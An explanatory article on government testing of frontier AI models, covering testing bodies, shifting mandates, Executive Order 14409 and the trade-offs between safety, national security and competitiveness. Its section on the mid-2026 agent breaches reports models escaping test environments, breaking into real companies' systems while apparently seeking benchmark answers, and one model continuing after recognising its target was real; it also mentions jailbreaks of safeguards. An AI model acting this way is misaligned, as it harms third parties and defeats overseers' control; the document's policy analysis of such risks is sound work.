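# Government safety testing of frontier AI, and how it is weighed against national security and competitiveness

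## What government testing is and which aims it serves

In government safety testing of frontier AI, public bodies examine *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They usually do this with the consent of the companies that build the models, and often before the public can use them. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so a tester cannot check it against one intended use, as an engineer might check a brake.

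What counts as a frontier model also changes quickly. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on the apprentice-level hacking tasks that British government testers gave them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks.

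### Kinds of test

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. British testers have built a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover. They estimate that a person would need about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

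*Safeguard testing* measures how well a model's protections prevent misuse. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add monitoring that catches harmful answers before the user sees them. Testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way past these protections. The AI Security Institute tried to make two models, released six months apart, answer forbidden questions about biological misuse. An expert got past the older model's protections in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new one. The institute had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested.

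*Pre-deployment testing* is any testing done before the developer releases a model to the public or to outside customers, whatever the test measures. For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The test of Mythos Preview in a simulated network attack was also pre-deployment testing.

Testers need to measure a model's capability separately from its safeguards because a refusal can look like an inability. Developers therefore often give American government testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A single set of questions can still test both. DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI built with the US government, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale told FedScoop that roughly 30 models answered correctly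 about half the time (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Even when a model recognised a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered.

### Who takes part

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the American testing body and the industry's main point of contact in the government. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and its official abbreviation has been CAISSI since the autumn of 2026. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has over 100 technical staff. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, leads the design of classified benchmarks that determine whether a model's hacking ability calls for special handling. The EU AI Office, part of the European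 Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal power to evaluate them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all signed testing agreements with CAISI.

### Three aims

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory that houses CAISI, announced CAISI's 2026 agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement lists several benefits: better products, and a clear view within government of both what AI can do and "the state of international AI competition". Such lists mix three aims that each require something different from a test.

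*Safety assurance* is evidence, good enough to act on, that a model will not cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Most of the people who want it have no access to the model's inner workings. They include users, legislators, businesses that will depend on the model, and groups such as the Federation of American Scientists, whose *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) opposes accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". To serve them, a test must cover the harms that matter, finish before the decision it is meant to inform, and produce evidence that outsiders can check. The usual comparison is with car safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how American officials run cars into walls, share the data with the public and use it to set standards. Assurance fails when a model passes and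 then does serious harm, when testers find a danger and nobody acts, or when they find none but outsiders have no grounds to believe them.

*National security*, as an aim of testing, means learning what a model would let an enemy or one's own side do, in time to prepare. Defence and intelligence agencies want this, as do the political leaders they advise. They need an accurate measure of the model's full capabilities in the fields where an attack would do the most harm, delivered to people with the clearance to use it. Publishing the results adds little and may help the enemy. The agencies and leaders mainly fear being surprised by what a model can do. When Britain founded its institute, part of the stated mission was to "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A leak would also be a failure, and the Congressional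 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that government files full of model details and cyber-threat data are themselves a target.

*Capability promotion* is government effort to make domestic AI stronger, more widely used and more competitive abroad. Economic ministries, developers and their investors want it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made an early case for it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), arguing that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. A useful test for this purpose is quick and predictable, and buyers trust its results. It may also show how domestic models compare with foreign ones. The test fails if it delays a company long enough to make it lose its lead without removing any danger. A test that approves every model also fails eventually, because buyers stop trusting it once an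 approved model has done visible damage.

### One model, three answers

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Kestrel and plans to release it in three weeks. When government testers turn the safeguards off, Kestrel finds previously unknown flaws in common office software and takes over most of the simulated networks they give it. It refuses to attack anything with the safeguards on, but an expert finds a jailbreak in an afternoon. As far as anyone knows, no foreign model is nearly as capable.

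An official who cared only about safety assurance would ask the company to hold Kestrel back until it had fixed the jailbreak and the testers had tried again. The official would also want to know whether Kestrel, given a harmless task, ever breaks into systems nobody told it to touch. This is a practical worry, since *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed breaches of other companies' systems by their own AI tools. The official would let the public read the findings, at least after the company had fixed the jailbreak.

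An official concerned only with national security would want the government to have Kestrel first and few people to know about it. Agencies could use it to find and repair flaws in their own networks. They might also keep some of the flaws for use against foreign networks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to assess advanced models for offensive as well as defensive cyber operations. This official might agree to a later public release, but each week of exclusive access is worth something.

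The aim of promoting capability favors releasing Kestrel on schedule, with government help. Banks and power companies might get it early so that they can fix their own software, and its developer could tell customers at home and abroad that the government had tested it. The worry is that testing will take three months instead of three weeks while a foreign rival catches up.

All three officials would want the company to fix the jailbreak. The fix would make users safer, deprive hostile hackers of a tool, and give the company a sounder product to sell. The three aims overlap considerably because repairs like this serve all of them. Government testing's contribution to better safeguards is harder to judge, because companies were adding their own defences over the same period.

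Officials with different aims disagree about how much to publish. Safety assurance requires outsiders to see the evidence, national security often requires keeping it from them, and officials promoting industry would be happy to publish only the good results. The American government has leaned towards secrecy. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute published the trends from two years of testing, saying that openness builds trust, but withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks.

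The length of testing is a second difficulty. The June 2026 order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a model before trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a month may be too short to identify the risks. It is also a long wait for a company with close rivals.

The government also wants to use the model. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that is impatient to use Kestrel has a motive to excuse its faults, and the developer has a motive to please the agency. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching safety ideas with their federal contracts in mind.

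Different aims also call for testing different risks. The classified American benchmark covers hacking. The British institute began with risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, and has since studied people's emotional dependence on chatbots. The US government chose chemistry for DualChem after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. If Kestrel gave dangerous medical advice, a hacking benchmark would not detect it, and a safety official would consider that a gap even if the security official did not.

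### Why governments test and why companies let them

Companies test their own models and usually know them better than officials do. In his 2023 speech, Sunak gave two reasons for not relying on company testing alone. He argued that developers are competing to build the best models fastest, so they should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The second reason has some force, because a company can see that its model explains a step in making a weapon but may not know that a hostile group is stuck on that step. CAISI can test in classified settings, and it draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI risks to national security.

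Governments can also keep their tests out of models' training data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments should hold their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones, which makes good scores hard to trust. A public body can also examine models from across the industry. The UK institute had examined more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that no competitor could have obtained.

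Governments have a conflict of interest when they test products from an industry they want to see succeed, just as companies do when they test their own. Critics of the White House's growing control over CAISI told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings out of deference to the industry.

Developers' reasons for agreeing are less obvious, since testing takes up their time and exposes their secrets. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all warmly welcomed the British institute at its launch, but praise at a launch proves little by itself. The practical benefits are better evidence of why they agree. Expert testers attack the company's model and give it a list of things to fix; NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised such feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A government test also lends credibility that a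 company cannot give itself. By 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, ABC News reported.

Cooperating may also help developers avoid stricter rules. Sunak presented testing as an alternative to rushing into regulation, and the 2026 American order stops short of licensing. But developers can face considerable pressure to agree to a voluntary request. In 2026 the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills, and a developer that saw this may find a 30-day review much less burdensome. Taking part still has drawbacks, including probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own test results. If a major developer decides that these drawbacks are too great, a voluntary scheme does not cover its models.

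### Timeline

- November 2023: Britain launches its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announces its own.
- April 2024: The two institutes agree to test models jointly.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign memoranda of understanding with the US institute.
- December 2024: The two institutes publish their joint pre-deployment evaluation of o1.
- February and June 2025: The British body becomes the AI Security Institute, and the American one becomes CAISI.
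- December 2025: The UK AI Security Institute publishes its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign new agreements with CAISI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- August 2026: The White House finalises voluntary tests of models' hacking ability.
- November 2026: The administration declines to hand over key documents on the testing framework, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

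## Deciding what the tests are for

Politicians usually make the first decision about which risks a testing body should look for. A president or minister names priorities, and officials turn them into a list of risks in an order or a statement. The testing body's staff then build tests for those risks and ask developers for models to run them on. A change in the politicians' wording can affect the testing staff's work within a year. In August 2024 NIST described its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a basis for research on "capabilities and safety risks". By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to match new directives from the Commerce secretary, and NIST gave the purpose of its testing as assessing capabilities and advancing "the state of AI security".

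### Five mandates

President Biden set the broadest mandate in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023). Its opening paragraph covers fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. Biden concentrated testing on powerful general-purpose models that could do serious damage, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating hacking, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies building such models had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to expose its faults. Until NIST wrote guidance, those reports had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, the use of models to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself.

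A year later the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum that put the US AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing. The institute was to test for dangers in hacking, biology, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", while the Energy Department took nuclear risks. Tests were also to address privacy, discrimination, free expression and other civil rights "as appropriate". Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security". The institute had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two models for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the ability to build other models with the same capabilities. The memorandum set no deadline for civil rights tests, so testing for bias was already optional while Biden was in office.

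Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services.

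President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That June his Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". In July the administration added testing duties in America's AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces.

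| Mandate | Risks named | Risks dropped | Duties to promote industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; evasion of human control; self-copying; bias, fraud and disinformation | None (first in the series) | Support innovation and competition; attract foreign talent; lead the world in AI |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear dangers; autonomy; civil rights "as appropriate" | Disinformation, from the list of tests | Preserve the American lead; encourage investment |
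| UK renaming statement, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks; fraud; child sexual abuse | Bias; freedom of speech | Raise public confidence so that people and firms adopt AI faster |
| Commerce Department statement, June 2025 | Hacking; biological and chemical dangers; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Autonomy; bias, privacy and other civil rights | "Enhance" American innovation; resist foreign regulation; secure American dominance of AI standards |
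| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; foreign influence; Chinese censorship | Misinformation, diversity and climate change, from NIST's risk guidance | Speed up adoption; export American AI; oppose burdensome rules abroad |

### Where the risks went

Hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons appear in all five documents. Governments of different parties in two countries kept these three risks while changing almost everything else.

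In Britain, responsibility for bias moved to another part of the same department. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said it would be dealt with through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. In the United States, no one took over the work in its old form. The Action Plan told NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its guidance, but it also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and told agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". American officials therefore still have to assess political slant in AI, though they have stopped asking whether a model treats a job applicant unfairly.

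Biden's order and memorandum both addressed loss of control. Kyle's press release did not, but ten days later his letter to the committee cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". Lutnick left autonomy off his list, but it returned a month later in the Action Plan as a research problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to work with CAISI on AI control and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. The stated reason was that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, likewise called the opacity of today's models "a serious national security risk", and the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, judged in a commentary that the plan's research proposals would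 probably make frontier AI more secure. This reasoning gives a defence ministry cause to fund research on loss of control, but it does not oblige anyone to test the next model for it.

Lutnick also gave CAISI a lobbying role alongside its testing work. He asked it to test adversaries' AI for backdoors and foreign influence, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A foreign regulator could use a published finding that an American model is dangerous, so an official with both duties has a reason to withhold one. The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) noted its "somewhat contradictory language", since CAISI was to hold companies to national security standards without letting those standards limit them.

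### Whether the work changed with the words

Kyle insisted that the British institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. In a written statement to MPs, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle referred to the priorities "they have always focused on". The record mostly supports these claims. British testers were giving models hacking tasks by late 2023, more than a year before the institute was renamed.

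The institute also kept doing work that its new name does not suggest, such as research on emotional dependence on chatbots. In 2026 the mission statement on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page referred broadly to "the risks posed by advanced AI". The clearest additions were a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and Kyle's instruction to test models "open or closed". That instruction appears to have had results. A chart from the institute that OpenAI (2026) reprinted in July compares the hacking skills of the leading models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

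The American wording changed more. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI was expected to move from safety to speeding up AI. Instead, it kept testing, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. However, nearly all the work it has publicised is about security, and none of it includes the civil rights tests that Biden asked for "as appropriate".

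Political interest in testing then revived for reasons unrelated to anyone's mandate. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the White House's change of course to more powerful models, above all Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic limited in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the NSA director decide which models count as *covered frontier models*, based on hacking ability alone. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as a further step in a shift from AI safety to AI security. The government now wanted more testing, but for a narrower range of risks than in 2024.

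### The case for a narrow mandate, and the case against

The two sides of this argument do not always mean the same thing by "security". The Congressional Research Service gives the example of protecting AI systems from cyberattack. Kyle meant protecting citizens from people who use AI to attack them. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* uses "safety" to cover both, along with misinformation from chatbots and AI's wider effects on society. Neither meaning of security covers a model that does harm without being attacked or told to attack.

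Lutnick's word "demonstrable" suggests one reason for a short list, which is that some risks can be measured more objectively than others. Two testers with opposite politics will count the same number of completed steps in a simulated network attack. Bias is harder to measure because people disagree about what a fair answer is. A testing body that settles such questions by itself can attract political hostility, as the Action Plan's treatment of diversity guidance shows. Critics can reply that a risk isn't important just because it is easy to measure. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also easy enough to count, such as a model going beyond the limits of its task.

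A second reason is durability. On this view, a mandate without diversity or disinformation gives a hostile new government little reason to close the institute. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, yet the institute and its agreements with developers survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which took the continuation of the "core mission under a new name" as a sign of support from both parties. LawAI argues in its commentary that guarding against AI-assisted weapons ought to be a bipartisan priority. Carvao (2025) thinks much was lost, including one of the institute's purposes. In a second article, he described the renaming as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

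Advocates of a narrow mandate also point out that only governments hold some secrets about hostile groups. A November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that private companies were short of national security expertise and argued for building up the government's own (CNAS 2025). This is a good argument for having governments test weapons risks, but it does not show that they should test nothing else. A public body can run classified tests for nerve agents and ordinary ones for everything else, which is the division the 2024 memorandum was built on.

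The main objection to a narrow mandate is that it covers only deliberate harm. Every risk in Kyle's press release involves someone using AI to do harm, which leaves out accidents and *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something its users did not want. Kyle clearly knew about this gap, because he wrote to the committee about it, but he only promised to pay attention to it and did not assign any tests.

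The other objection concerns public trust, and the evidence on it is thinner. The British government wants its institute to raise confidence in AI so that people will use it. If people worry mostly about false information or unfair decisions, they may not be reassured when a model passes a test on nerve agents. Kyle answered that dropping bias brought the institute "into line with public expectations", and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. Neither of the programmes he named, as he described them, tests frontier models before release. If a frontier model did treat some users unfairly, the institute would have no particular duty to find out. Carvao's worry about accountability rests on the language of the American announcement. He may be right, but showing that anyone's trust had fallen would require surveys from before and after the renamings.

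### The agent breaches of mid-2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

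Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the connection was live. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

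Experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, saw the OpenAI case as misalignment. "The AI itself was the attacker," he wrote in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that it should make people "take loss of control seriously". Junade Ali, a cybersecurity specialist, gave a more ordinary explanation in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. He said someone had given a hacking agent an indirect route to the internet, and the agent used it in order to cheat on a benchmark.

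Both readings have some support, because the two companies' cases differ. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for the developer, but it is reasonable when the models had false information about where they were. It fits one of the three models badly, because that model recognised that its target was real and carried on. OpenAI's case looks more like misalignment. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company conceded that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot".

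A government mandate limited to testing hacking ability would have caught part of this, because officials could have learned that these models were able to break into a real company. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complicated attacks, and OpenAI cited that work in its first disclosure. Anyone who read the finding had good reason to check the security of the test environment.

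It could not have shown them that the models would do so unasked. In a hacking test, the examiner orders an attack and scores how far it gets. The score does not normally reflect whether the model respects the limits of the exercise, and a model that ignores them may even score higher. When Anthropic's three models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest continued, the second convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with real work, but hacking scores would not show it.

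Pre-deployment testing may also miss a prototype that nobody plans to release. Biden's order would have come closer to covering such models, because it required companies to report training a powerful model whether or not they meant to sell it. The current American framework lets developers request an assessment of a model still under development, but doesn't require them to.

A broader mandate alone would not have been enough either. Anthropic found six offending runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same independent risk, a government tester who repeated the exercises 500 times would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing even one. Testing a model's character would not have revealed that a contractor had left a connection open. Officials would have needed the company's own test records and a right to be told about accidents. According to AEI's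 *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the OpenAI breach. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* criticizes the same gap at the federal level, where officials know only what the company chose to tell them.

Rozen reported that the White House finished its voluntary hacking tests days after the second disclosure, but Trump had ordered them in June, so they were not a response to the breaches. The framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials added anything about models that act without instructions. The Center for a New American Security argued in late July that misalignment had arrived in the real world and that reliably aligning frontier models was still an unsolved scientific problem. It warned of consequences "far graver than a cyber breach"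 if capabilities keep outpacing control (CNAS, 2026). Lutnick's request could cover this risk, because he asked for tests of demonstrable risks "such as" hacking and weapons, and after July 2026 it is hard to argue that a model acting outside its instructions is not a demonstrable risk.

### Signs of a badly set mandate

A testing body's list of risks is probably out of date if officials repeatedly learn about the same kind of serious failure from company announcements and the body has no test for it. Officials will inevitably learn about some failures this way, since developers see their models first.

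When a government drops a risk from its testing list, its documents should show which office is now responsible for it, so that any gap is visible before something goes wrong. Kyle's letter does this for bias, although the programmes he chose are a poor substitute for testing. Lutnick's statement names no office for autonomy or civil rights.

Government tests may also treat the same fault differently in American and foreign models. CAISI's instructions on "covert, malicious behavior" concern adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its developer would pose much the same problem for users, but an official would need to cite a different clause to justify testing for it.

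Conflicts between duties are harder to see from outside. An office can be required both to find faults in American models and to defend American companies against foreign rules, with neither duty given priority. Its staff then have to decide which comes first each time they find an embarrassing fault, and they are likely to do so in private.

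## Choosing the testing body and its legal powers

A government can assign frontier model testing to a civilian standards agency, an intelligence agency, an office inside a ministry, a regulator, or an assessor outside government. Most of these bodies cannot demand access to a model or block its release, and nearly all answer to a parent organization with other interests in AI.

| Body | Parent | Staff and budget | Power to compel access | Power to stop a release | Access to secrets |
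|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce Department, through NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | None | None | Through other agencies |
| NSA | US Defense Department | Both classified | None under Executive Order 14409 | None under the order | Extensive |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None | None | Through defence and intelligence partners |
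| EU AI Office | European Commission | About 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Yes, by law | Yes, for models on the EU market | Little; national governments keep their own |
| Outside assessors | None, or a sponsoring agency | Varies widely | None, unless a law requires audits | None | Only those with security clearance |

### The candidates

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes measurement standards and cannot punish the companies it works with. Developers can therefore show CAISI a flawed model without handing evidence to a regulator, which is probably the best argument for putting testing there. But CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it, and it is short of money. Congress appropriated at most $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The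 British institute has several times as much.

CAISI gets secret knowledge it lacks from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They lend experts and facilities, and together they develop tests and attack models. A weapons specialist at a national laboratory can therefore help write a test that CAISI could not write alone. But the specialist still works for another department, which can call its people back when it needs them.

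The British institute's parent ministry is also responsible for getting people and businesses to use AI. The ministry can provide the institute with money and computing power and bring its findings to ministers. But the minister who receives a worrying result may have just announced a partnership with the company concerned, as Kyle did with Anthropic on the day he renamed the institute. No statute protects the institute's independence. Its best protection may be its reputation, because a minister who suppressed a finding would risk losing the experts who make it valuable.

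The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with statutory powers over developers. The Commission asked it to encourage European AI as well as supervise the most powerful models. Its staff's work ranges from research policy to drafting guidance, and AI safety is one of several units. Its legal power to inspect a model is of limited use if it doesn't have enough people who know what to look for.

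Outside assessors include companies, charities and university laboratories. They can specialise, and some publish their results, but they usually depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment. Their role grew in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an accord that President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It commits participating companies to independent external auditors and a committee to review the auditors' findings. Earlier that month, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification can screen out incompetent auditors, but it does less to prevent auditors from going easy on a developer to keep its business.

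Some tests suit one kind of body much better than another. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may require national security expertise, while a third party might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This division is sensible because tests of agent behavior need few state secrets, but they do need deep access to the model, which an outside assessor has no right to demand.

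### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration gave the NSA the leading role. Section 3 of the June 2026 order gave three departments 60 days to design a testing scheme: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA), and Homeland Security (through CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency).

The agencies had to begin with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that would measure only models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The White House told them to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably so that it can change as models improve, as the law firm Cooley suggests in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will reach the threshold, and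 that the public will get no chance to comment on it.

The NSA director then designates models as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The drafting is loose, because the director makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or judging a particular model against it. Cooley and the Federation of American Scientists both read the order as putting the director in charge of designating models. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still under development. The order provides no appeal, and its closing provisions create no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

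A developer whose model qualifies can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only one week would still be within the terms. Officials must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders, but the order does not specify what they should do with the model during that time. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, officials originally planned a 90-day period and shortened it to placate the industry.

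The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date for releasing it to anyone else. Just Security notes that the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among themselves and their partners indefinitely. That could suit an official worried about hackers, since fewer people would have the model, but it would be bad for American companies that aren't partners, which would have to compete without it.

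The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria, although an earlier section gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need covered models for their defence. Early access is worth money because if Kestrel, the imaginary model that finds unknown flaws in office software, went to one security company a month before its competitors, that company could repair its customers' systems first and advertise that it had. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market in which certain companies get the best models early. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on the function a partner performs.

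The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one anyway, because the order invokes no statute and Congress has not passed a law for the purpose. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The government can therefore still restrict a developer's model without turning this scheme into a licence, as the suspension of Anthropic's model showed.

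The Congressional Research Service observes that agencies must carry out the order from existing budgets, and that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmark needs and which organisations should do the technical work.

### What NIST is left to do

NIST has a small part in this scheme. The three lead departments had to consult the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they designed it, but NIST is not among those the NSA director consults about designations.

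NIST keeps the rest of its work. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. CAISI still has its voluntary agreements with developers, its unclassified tests and the TRAINS Taskforce. By September 2026 its name had also changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

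CAISI's remaining role matters because the order covers only hacking. If a model were mediocre at hacking but very good at advising on pathogens, CAISI would be the obvious federal body to test it, under an agreement that the developer could decline to sign.

### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Iris Liu, who wrote the proposal, argues that nobody outside the process can catch technical errors, which weakens the scheme's credibility. A threshold set too high could let a dangerous model reach customers unexamined, while one set too low could make ordinary models wait for a review they do not need.

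As a remedy, Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which outside institutions run for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would appoint such centres as assessors, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in roughly this way through the FedRAMP programme. Liu concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure buildings.

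These centres would be well insulated from the developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they would judge. They are much less independent of the NSA. All four do defence work, and the Institute for Defense Analyses centre is sponsored by the NSA. Such a centre could find a mistake in a benchmark but might be reluctant to tell its main customer that the whole approach was wrong. The public would also have to trust the centre's judgement without seeing its findings, unless officials let it publish at least a summary.

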